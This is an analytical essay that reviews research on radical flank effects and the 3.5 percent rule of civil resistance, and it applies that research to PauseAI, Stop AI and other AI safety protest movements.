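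In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics added 0.42 points to support for the moderates when the group using them made moderate demands, but only 0.05 when its demands were radical too. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance and was weaker in the climate experiment, so it may be due to chance. If the difference is real, it matters for groups like Stop AI, because a group that already makes extreme demands adds little to support for its movement's moderates by breaking the law.

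Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design made it easy to contrast the two groups. Participants read about both within minutes and had to answer comprehension questions about each. Nobody told them that the groups were really the same people. No version described the moderate group alone, so the experiments compare the effect of a radical second group with that of a moderate one, but don't show whether moderates would do better on their own.

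### Experiments that found a backlash

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) studied extreme protest in *The Activist's Dilemma*, defining it as actions that people see as highly disruptive, harmful to others, or both. The more extreme a movement's actions were, the less people supported the movement. Their support for its central cause also fell, largely regardless of their previous views. The dilemma is that extreme actions also attract publicity and put pressure on institutions. An earlier version, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, reports experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests in which people withdrew support because they identified less with the movement.

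The two papers' findings about moderates are compatible, because Feinberg and colleagues measured support for the movement that protested, while Simpson and colleagues also measured support for a separate group. Their findings about the cause itself differ, because it lost support only in Feinberg and colleagues' earlier work.

A much larger French experiment is harder to reconcile with a positive flank effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested four protests on a representative sample of 8,001 people: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, and damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. They reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for climate policies, and the more extreme protests caused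 larger reductions.

The French sample was probably large enough to detect an effect like the one Simpson and colleagues found. If the 8,001 people were split evenly between the four protests and a comparison group, each group would have about 1,600 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

The results of smaller studies fall between these. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research on 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive protest turned people against the activists but not against the wider climate movement. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) likewise found that people disliked obstructive climate protests but did not significantly change their minds about the activists' goals.

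*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with different results. In one, 485 people in Britain read an invented newspaper article about a protest against a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the other, 455 people in the United States read about a campaign against fracking, and the radicals lost support instead. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

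Moderates may be able to influence whether radicals help or hurt them. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists won more public support when they distanced themselves from radicals. If this applies more widely, moderates can't rely on the public to notice the difference on its own.

### Just Stop Oil and the M25

Just Stop Oil, founded in 2022, wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. It relied on small numbers of people to cause major disruption. Its activists threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in London, interrupted Wimbledon and blocked roads. From 7 to 11 November 2022 they climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, often with only one or two people on each, and stopped traffic.

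Social Change Lab knew the protest dates in advance and used them to look for a radical flank effect outside the laboratory. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. Friends of the Earth, a large and law-abiding environmental charity, served as the moderate group. Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson, Cathy Rogers and James Ozden published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Ozden and Ostarek had already released the data in *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (2023).

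The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Social Change Lab equates this with 1.75 million people, but that figure appears to include children, and 2.6 percent of Britain's roughly 54 million adults is about 1.4 million. The share who said they had heard of Just Stop Oil rose from 87 to 92 percent, although taking the first survey may have made some people pay more attention to the group.

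The study had no control group, because the protests were on national news and nobody could be kept from seeing them. This is a serious weakness because the UN climate summit COP27 opened the day before the protests began and lasted until 18 November. Social Change Lab accepts that the summit may explain the overall rise in support for Friends of the Earth, and thinks it was probably the main reason support for climate policies also rose.

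Its argument for a flank effect therefore depends on differences between individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more between the surveys also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. If the summit had caused both changes, one would expect these people to have become more supportive of climate policies too, but they did not.

Even if this link is causal, the effect is small. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives a rise in support of 0.02 points, about a third of the actual rise of 0.06, so the flank effect would account for less than one of the 2.6 percentage points.

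The link may not be causal. Someone who followed environmental news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both groups. Some people may also exaggerate both their knowledge of a protest group and their approval of a charity to make a good impression. The survey asked about the two groups together, which could have led people to draw a contrast they would not otherwise have drawn.

There were faint signs of polarisation too. People who were more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies more if they already identified with Friends of the Earth, and less if they did not. This difference was not statistically significant for changes between the two surveys. Social Change Lab had found no loss of support for climate policies in three earlier polls around Just Stop Oil's protests of April 2022. The organisation suggests that those protests disrupted the public less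 because they targeted oil depots.

Oscar Berglund and colleagues followed Just Stop Oil for three years in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*. They write that surveys conducted around real events provide very slight evidence of a flank effect. They also found the group extremely good at getting attention. In April 2023 it received more newspaper coverage than Extinction Rebellion's Big One, whose crowd was at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest.

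The publicity Just Stop Oil received did little to explain its demand for an end to new oil and gas licences. About 14 percent of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned licences. In a small survey in July 2023, 83 percent of 250 people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Just 16 percent of the public viewed the group favourably, though concern about climate change stayed high. Public opinion turned against a ban on new licences in the summer of 2023 and later turned back. Berglund and colleagues think the Conservative government's arguments were a likelier cause than the protests.

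Politicians cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher protest laws, and in July 2024 a judge sentenced five of its members to between four and five years in prison. In March 2025 the group said it would end its disruptive protests because the government had adopted its demand. Berglund and colleagues say nobody can tell whether any party would have taken a different position without Just Stop Oil.

### Nonviolent campaigns with armed flanks

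The best evidence on violence, a more extreme tactic than blocking a road, comes from a very different kind of campaign. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All were maximalist, meaning they aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. In 48 of them, an armed group was fighting the same opponent or another armed conflict was under way in the country.

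Campaigns with an armed flank succeeded 46 percent of the time (22 of 48), compared with 60 percent (35 of 58) for those without one. The difference is not statistically significant. With so few cases, the data are compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 33 percentage points lower to about 4 points higher for campaigns with an armed flank. The success rate was lowest, at 41 percent, when the armed group had emerged from within the movement.

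Chenoweth and Schock also estimate that campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with 100,000 for campaigns without one, after controlling for population. Their regression implies an even larger gap, nearly threefold. Since larger campaigns were more likely to succeed, violence could indirectly hurt a campaign by discouraging people from taking part. Causation could also run the other way, with activists taking up arms because a nonviolent campaign failed to attract enough people.

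To look at causes more closely, Chenoweth and Schock compared four campaigns in which armed groups were already active or appeared when participation peaked. They found that violence harmed the campaigns in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa between 1952 and 1961. It both helped and harmed the Philippine campaign of 1983 to 1986 and South Africa's later campaign against apartheid. They conclude that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite an armed flank but seldom because of one.

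### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different outcomes. Almost every study that measured the radicals' own popularity found that extreme tactics reduced it. Support for the wider cause either fell or did not change. Support for moderate groups either did not change or rose slightly, at least when the radicals stopped short of serious violence. A campaigner who cites Simpson and colleagues and a critic who cites Feinberg and colleagues may therefore both be right, because they are talking about different groups.

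The remaining conflict between the French experiment and the American ones probably relates to what participants compared. Simpson and colleagues compared a radical group with a second moderate group and made the distinction very clear, while the French researchers compared extreme protests with a control condition. National politics may also matter, as may the use of invented groups, since people have no existing opinion of them.

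These studies also cover only short periods. A contrast between radical and moderate groups that has an effect within minutes may fade, and people may then remember only vaguely that climate or AI activists did something alarming. The M25 study covered a little over two weeks. None of the experiments measured what happens after a year of hostile headlines, by which time a government may also have changed the law.

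### Law-breaking and violence around AI safety activism

Stop AI's two founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, had been involved in PauseAI. They wanted to use civil disobedience, but Holly Elmore of PauseAI US refused. "I kicked them out," she told Fortune. Stop AI then concentrated on OpenAI's premises in San Francisco. In early December 2025, Reichstadter went to jail on suspicion of breaking a judge's order to stay away from the premises.

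Courts have since become harsher. In August 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old from San Francisco, began a 14-day sentence for her part in a Stop AI protest at OpenAI's doors (Al Bawaba, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) also calls her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, presumably meaning the first to serve a sentence. The same month, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026).

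These protests were nonviolent, but two other incidents led the press to connect AI activism with violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner had threatened to kill people at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and had then disappeared. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders from the group in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

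On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him on its chat server over two years and said none explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

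Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, argued in Fortune that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. That would be an effect of moderates on radicals, the reverse of a radical flank effect. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that campaigning for regulation or a pause is quite different from trying to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring such campaigners could increase resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly argued that nonviolent organising gives frightened people an alternative to violence. Two incidents are far too few to decide between these views.

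### What this could mean for PauseAI

Nobody appears to have published a poll or an experiment on how the November threat, the April attack or Stop AI's blockades affected support for PauseAI or any other moderate AI group. Any conclusion has to come from research on other movements.

That research suggests PauseAI will gain little from Stop AI at present. A contrast between two groups can help the moderate one only if people have heard of both and can tell them apart. Nine in ten Britons said they knew of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth had been a familiar charity for decades. PauseAI and Stop AI are young groups with similar names, and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. A newspaper reader who vaguely remembers them could easily blame one for the other's actions. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban probably does not make a pause look moderate either, since radical demands did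 little to help moderate groups in the experiments.

PauseAI seems to have responded to the attack as the Austrian experiment suggests a group should. It had already banned illegal activity and expelled the people who wanted to break the law, and it condemned the attack at once. But the attack still took up its time and attention. When it happened, Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and she ended up answering questions about the suspect. Sizemore said some Stop AI members were anxious about being associated with the attack. If others feel the same, violence could keep people away from lawful protests, as it may have done in the campaigns Chenoweth and Schock studied.

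Any damage the attack did to PauseAI did not stop it growing in Britain, where sign-ups surged five months later. This is weak evidence about the attack's effect, because September's alarming news would have brought in recruits anyway and might have brought in more without the attack. British sign-ups are also a poor guide to the effect in the United States, where the attack took place.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a news report about a Stop AI blockade, a report about the April attack, or an unrelated article, then show everyone the same description of PauseAI. Half of those who read about the attack could also see PauseAI's condemnation of it. Each of the four versions would need about 800 people to detect an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found. The results would be useful to campaigners, who have not settled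 their argument over tactics. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho 2026) describes a gap between AI safety advocates' claims about how urgent the danger is and their openness to drastic measures.

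## Campaign data behind the 3.5 percent claim

The experiments on protest measure small shifts in opinion. The 3.5 percent claim is much stronger, because it means that a movement will win if it gets that share of the population to take part. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth presented the figure in a 2013 TEDx talk. According to Commons Library's summary of the talk, a government challenged by 3.5 percent of its people must either accommodate them or, in extreme cases, disintegrate. Activists like the claim because it gives them a specific recruitment target.

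### How Chenoweth arrived at the figure

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. These include the 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth and Schock's later study of armed flanks. Almost all of the 323 were maximalist campaigns, such as revolutions and independence struggles. Each needed at least 1,000 participants to be included, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*. Chenoweth and Stephan spent about two years collecting cases from encyclopedias, case studies, news reports and other scholars' lists. They classified each campaign by its main method, so a campaign of strikes and marches counted as nonviolent even if some people threw stones.

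To count as a success, a campaign had to achieve all its stated goals within a year of its peak and have a discernible effect on the outcome. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020) gives a looser deadline of two years after the campaign ended. Campaigns that won significant concessions but not their full goals counted as limited successes. India's independence movement was one of these, because the British took more than a year to leave.

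Chenoweth and Stephan measured peak participation as the number of people observed at a campaign's largest single event, usually a mass demonstration, not the total who took part over the years. In the talk, Chenoweth spoke of "active and sustained participation", which suggests people who keep coming back, but the data don't record whether they did. A campaign that brought out 4 percent of the population for one afternoon would be above the threshold, while one that brought out a different 1 percent every week for a year would not.

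Chenoweth worked out the 3.5 percent figure after the book appeared, while preparing a workshop for activists. The political scientist Mark Lichbach had earlier suggested that no government could survive if 5 percent of its population mobilised against it. Chenoweth checked this against the new data and found no failed campaigns above 3.5 percent.

### Why so few cases cannot make a law

If the largest campaign on a list succeeded, there will be a size above which every campaign on the list succeeded. That threshold is the size of the largest failure. If that failure had drawn a slightly bigger crowd, or if historians had estimated its crowd differently, activists would now be quoting another number. Estimates of the crowd at the 1983 CND demonstration in Hyde Park differ by a factor of four, and crowds under dictatorships are no easier to count, so a figure given to one decimal place is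 far more precise than the evidence behind it.

Few of the 106 nonviolent campaigns can have reached the 3.5 percent threshold. Of the 106, 57 succeeded, and Chenoweth says that most of those never reached it, so at most 28 successful campaigns did.

An unbroken run of successes in such a small group does not rule out a fair number of future failures. If the true failure rate above the threshold is f, the chance that n campaigns all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance at the usual cut-off of 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the data cannot rule out, which is about 10 percent for 28 campaigns and 26 percent for ten.

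Even these calculations overstate the evidence for the 3.5 percent claim, because they treat each campaign as a separate test. The independence movements of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania count as three successes, but all three depended on the same decisions in Moscow.

The pattern is still unlikely to be pure luck. If size made no difference, each campaign would have had about a 54 percent chance of success, and all ten would succeed only about once in 500 tries. The data therefore support the claim that very large campaigns usually do better than small ones, but they don't show a threshold at 3.5 percent.

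### Chenoweth's own cautions

Chenoweth has been more careful than many of the people who quote the figure. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, which Chenoweth first published in 2020, calls the figure a description of past movements and a rule of thumb. It also reports an exception in Bahrain, where the uprising that began in 2011 failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak.

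Bahrain had about 1.2 million residents at the time, so 6 percent was roughly 75,000 people. More than half of residents were foreigners, so if nearly all the protesters were citizens, their share of the citizen population was over 12 percent. The monarchy survived with help from Saudi troops, who had no friends or cousins in the crowd. That removed one of the main ways large protests bring down governments.

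Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as a second exception, but this case is disputed. The party behind Brunei's 1962 revolt had a large following and had just won an election, but the revolt was an armed uprising, which British troops put down within days. Bahrain is the only clear failure unless the revolt counts as a nonviolent campaign, in which case the claim was already false for the period from 1900 to 2006.

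A movement can also pass the threshold and still wait years to succeed, as happened in Poland. Solidarity, an independent trade union founded in 1980, had 10 million members within months, according to Harvard Kennedy School. That was more than a quarter of all Poles. The government imposed martial law in December 1981, and partly free elections came only in 1989. Membership is not the same as attendance at a single event, but few movements will ever have more support than Solidarity did.

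Chenoweth also warns that organisation, momentum and good leadership are probably as important as size and often come before it. For example, a union federation with branches in every town can fill the capital with marchers and also stop the trains and the power stations. If the strikes bring down the government, the size of the march will predict success without having caused it. A group that copied the march without building the branches would not get the same result.

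People may also join a campaign because it already looks likely to win. Similarly, campaigns may turn to violence because they are unlikely to win, which would skew the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns. A commenter in the online discussion *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule* imagined causes whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Only those with a chance below 10 percent turn to violence, which triples their chances. Nonviolent campaigns would then succeed 55 percent of the time and violent ones 15 percent, even though violence had helped every campaign that used it. Chenoweth tried to rule this out by checking whether outside conditions predicted the choice of nonviolence, and found that they did not.

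Nonviolent campaigns have become smaller and less successful since the period that the data cover. They succeeded 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent of the time since 2010. Their average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population to 1.3 percent. Chenoweth thinks that governments have learned to keep their security forces loyal and that campaigns rely too much on street protest. Organisers can now gather a large crowd through social media in a few days, so a large crowd is weaker evidence that the organisation behind it can last.

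None of the original campaigns had heard of the 3.5 percent figure. According to Commons Library, Chenoweth warns that nobody knows whether the pattern will hold once people deliberately aim for that figure.

### Extinction Rebellion's use of the figure

Extinction Rebellion built much of its strategy on Chenoweth and Stephan's research. Its American branch told supporters that governments "inevitably concede or collapse" when 3.5 percent of the population keeps up active resistance. A video from the New York group showed the words "3.5% Participation = Always Successful." The standard recruitment talk said that 1 to 3 percent would be enough for massive social change or the fall of a regime, and Gail Bradbrook, a co-founder, gave a range of 1 to 3.4 percent. These lower numbers have even less support, since the data include failures below 3.5 percent.

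Kyle Matthews, a researcher in New Zealand who belonged to Extinction Rebellion, called this a misuse of the research. The campaigns in the data mostly faced dictators or foreign armies. None of the nonviolent ones took place in the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand, and none sought a new environmental law from an elected parliament. Roger Hallam said that anyone who doubted the model was "social scientifically illiterate", but he also said that it was being tried in a Western democracy for the first time. Matthews points out that these statements contradict each other, because social science can't have proved that the model works in a Western democracy if it had never been tried in one.

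Matthews also argued that dictatorships and elected governments respond differently to crowds. A dictator's power depends partly on hiding how many people oppose him, and a huge crowd reveals how many there are. An elected government can accept a few of the movement's demands, offer its leaders a role or send the issue to a committee. Matthews worried that the 3.5 percent figure had led Extinction Rebellion to concentrate on disrupting capital cities and neglect lobbying, school strikes and direct action against fossil fuel companies.

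The best reply is that Extinction Rebellion was asking for less than a revolution. An elected government can change a law without giving up power, and it has to face the voters again, so it might yield to a smaller crowd than a dictator would. Politicians know that marchers usually represent many more sympathisers who stay at home. Matthews also considers the defence that Extinction Rebellion could help moderate groups by acting as a radical flank. He answers that the group expected the government to meet Extinction Rebellion's own demands, which research on radical flanks does not predict.

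New Zealand provides the nearest thing to a test. On 27 September 2019 an estimated 170,000 people joined the climate strike there, almost exactly 3.5 percent of the population, and Greenpeace said this was enough to change the world. Six weeks later Parliament passed a law to cut most greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2050, with only one vote against. But the government had introduced the bill in May and the main opposition party supported it, so one cannot credit the strike with the law. The strike may still have made the bill harder to weaken.

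On 15 February 2003, between 750,000 people (the police estimate) and 2 million (the organisers' estimate) marched in London against the invasion of Iraq. That was between 1.3 and 3.4 percent of Britain's population, but Britain still joined the invasion the following month. It is hard to believe that the extra 100,000 marchers needed to reach 3.5 percent on the organisers' figure would have changed Tony Blair's mind, though supporters of the 3.5 percent claim can say that the march fell short of the threshold.

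Matthews is therefore right about what the data can prove. His criticism does not show that mass protest fails in democracies, and he does not say that it does. In reply to a question in 2016, Chenoweth said that researchers did not yet know whether the findings applied to campaigns with other aims, including anti-nuclear ones.

### Disputes over the dataset

Other critics doubt the data even for revolutions. Alexei Anisin argued in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) that Chenoweth and Stephan had left out relevant campaigns and ignored violence in many of those they called nonviolent. He added missing cases, extended the data back to 1800 and divided the campaigns into four categories.

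| Anisin's category | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 48% |
| Unarmed violence, such as rioting | 61% |
| Unarmed violence in reaction to state violence | 60% |
| Fully violent | 30% |

Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, gave the most detailed reply. Anisin put Madagascar's campaign of 1991 to 1993 in the unarmed violence category, although protesters threw rocks at only about three (2 percent) of its 147 recorded events. He also counted Molotov cocktails as unarmed violence. Adding campaigns from the 1800s raised the success rate of violent campaigns, but rebels then had weapons much closer to those of governments. Most importantly, large campaigns are more likely both to win and to include a riot that newspapers report, so riots may accompany success without causing it. Anisin defended his categories in *Reinforcing Criticisms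 of Civil Resistance* (2021) and accused the field of ideological bias.

Anisin's criticism weakens the comparison between violence and nonviolence more than it weakens the 3.5 percent claim. The campaigns most likely to be missing from the data are small nonviolent failures that the international press ignored. Adding them would lower the success rate of nonviolent campaigns but add no failures above the threshold. Historians are unlikely to have overlooked a failed uprising that involved 3.5 percent of a population. His objection to the categories is a bigger problem for the claim, because removing every campaign that involved rioting would leave even fewer nonviolent cases above 3.5 percent.

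The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq identified 13 South American campaigns missing from the first version of the dataset. Eleven were nonviolent, and three of those succeeded. Adding the eleven to the original 106 nonviolent campaigns would lower the success rate only from 54 to 51 percent. Chenoweth accepted that some cases were missing but said Lehoucq may have used different criteria for including a campaign.

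Small changes have a larger effect on the book's statistical models, which try to separate the effect of nonviolence from other influences. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran all eight models in the book's main table. The fullest models could use only 134 of the 323 campaigns, and adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the result. In three of the eight models, the book marked the effect of nonviolence as highly significant, but the marks referred to a joint test of nonviolence and the number of participants, and nonviolence was not significant by itself.

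Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, likewise found that the book had misreported some results and that others did not hold under reasonable changes to the models. They stress that these findings are not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued a new erratum and corrected tables in April 2026, and in August they published a working paper defending the evidence as "surprisingly strong".

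They have a reasonable argument on one point. If nonviolence works mainly by attracting more people, a model that holds the number of participants constant will hide most of its effect. In Dworschak's own replication, nonviolence was still strongly associated with success in the three models that used all 323 campaigns. This work concerns the choice of methods, so it doesn't directly support or refute the 3.5 percent claim. But researchers are still arguing over the book that the figure grew out of, which is a reason not to treat it as settled science.

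### The No Kings protests

Most Americans who quote the figure today do so because of Donald Trump's second presidency. The No Kings protests, which accuse Trump of ruling like a monarch, have tested whether organisers can reach 3.5 percent in a very large democracy. The United States has about 342 million people, so the threshold is about 12 million.

The Crowd Counting Consortium, a research project that Chenoweth helps to run, estimated that between 2 million and 4.8 million people, or 0.6 to 1.4 percent of the population, took part in more than 2,150 events on 14 June 2025. *Why protests matter* (Hubbell, 2026) gives a figure of about 7 million, or 2 percent, for the next protests, on 18 October 2025. Hubbell supports the movement and took the number from early tallies, so it is less reliable than the June estimate. Even if it is right, turnout was about 5 million people short of 3.5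 percent.

The fourth No Kings day, on 17 October 2026, had more events but far fewer people. Froomkin (2026), in *A quieter No Kings Day sends protesters to the polls*, counted more than 3,000 events in all 50 states but called the day "vastly smaller than the first three". Nobody seems to have made a reliable estimate of attendance. KQED's *No Kings Draws Crowds With Focus On Early Voting* (2026) mentions thousands of people, while Hubbell thought the total was probably in the millions.

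With congressional elections less than three weeks away, the organisers had changed their aim and used the events to get people to vote early. Some crowds marched straight to a ballot box. Indivisible, one of the groups behind the protests, said that early voting was up 51 percent on 2022 in postal districts with an event and 32 percent overall. Places that organise a protest probably have keener voters anyway, so the events probably didn't cause the whole difference.

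None of these protests reached the threshold, so they do not test the claim itself. They do suggest how hard the threshold is to reach in a large country, even for a movement with a famous opponent, national organisations and events within easy reach of most people. They also took place in a democracy, where people who want a different government can vote for one, an option that most campaigns in Chenoweth and Stephan's data did not have. At an election, 3.5 percent of the population is a small minority.

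### How far the benchmark movements were from 3.5 percent

None of the three movements used as benchmarks for AI safety activism reached 3.5 percent of the population in the United States, Britain or Germany. The last column of the table shows how many times larger each protest would have had to be to reach that share.

| Protest | Attendance | Share of population | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
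| No Kings, October 2025 | about 7 million | 2.0% | 1.7 times |
| Fridays for Future, Germany, 20 September 2019 | 1.4 million (organisers) | 1.7% | 2.1 times |
| Nuclear freeze, New York, June 1982 | 500,000 to 750,000 | 0.2 to 0.3% | 11 to 16 times |
| Extinction Rebellion, London, October 2019 | up to 20,000 | 0.03% | about 120 times |
| AI safety activism, London, November 2026 | about 1,000 | 0.0014% | about 2,400 times |

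The 1982 rally's share rises to 0.4 percent of Americans if it drew a million people, as later estimates suggest. The German figure falls to 0.6 percent if organisers exaggerated across the country as much as they seem to have in Berlin. The German and No Kings totals also combine events in many towns, whereas each of the others comes from a single city.

The freeze campaign passed 3.5 percent by another measure. Almost 11 million people, or 4.7 percent of all Americans, voted for a freeze in the autumn of 1982, but they did not get one. This is not an exception to the claim, because voting takes much less effort than the kinds of participation Chenoweth counted. But it suggests that reaching 3.5 percent in signatures or sign-ups would not be enough either.

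Britain has about 69.5 million people, so the 3.5 percent threshold is about 2.4 million, more than the organisers claimed for the 2003 Iraq march. Growing from 1,000 marchers to 2.4 million takes about 11.2 doublings (log₂ 2,400). Joseph Miller estimated a doubling time of seven months for PauseAI UK's early protests. At that rate, the growth would take six and a half years, until the middle of 2033. The two London marches of 2026 give doubling times of about three to nine months, at which the growth would take three to eight years.

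This calculation shows the size of the gap and is not a forecast. It assumes that a growth rate estimated from a few small crowds will continue until one British resident in 28 is marching. The last doubling would require another 1.2 million people to join in seven months. Movements run out of easy recruits long before they reach that size, though a shock like the news of September 2026 can briefly speed up their growth.

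Miller's scenario for success does not depend on the 3.5 percent claim, because its one million marchers would be only 1.4 percent of the British population.

### A demand that several governments must meet

Even 2.4 million marchers in London could not obtain an international pause on the most capable AI systems, because the British government cannot grant one. In nearly all the campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied, one opponent could end the dispute by resigning, withdrawing its troops or recognising a new state. An AI pause would need at least the United States and China to agree, since companies in both countries are building these systems.

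If the threshold applied to each country separately, the American movement would need 12 million people, almost 16 doublings from a march of 200 in San Francisco. China would need 49 million, under a government that does not allow independent mass protest. The threshold for the whole world would be about 290 million people, more than 70 times the number that Fridays for Future claimed for its largest day. The data provide no evidence that either version would work, because no campaign on the list had to persuade rival governments to act together.

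More realistically, a large movement in one country might make its government press the others to negotiate. The freeze campaign, the closest precedent, shows why this is difficult. Americans could march for a mutual freeze, but Soviet citizens could not freely do the same. A government facing a large AI protest could say that it supports a pause in principle and is waiting for its rivals, which would satisfy many voters without requiring the government to act.

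International agreements also take longer than the data's limit of one year from a campaign's peak. Reagan and Gorbachev signed their treaty on medium-range missiles five and a half years after the Central Park rally. A researcher applying the one-year limit would have recorded the freeze campaign as a failure, whatever the movement contributed to the treaty.

A single government could meet some demands on its own. Britain could require Google DeepMind, which is based in London, to submit its models for safety tests before release. The United States could go much further, because most of the leading companies are American. A protest in Washington or San Francisco can therefore influence those companies more directly than one of the same size in London, where AI safety activism has so far drawn its largest crowds.
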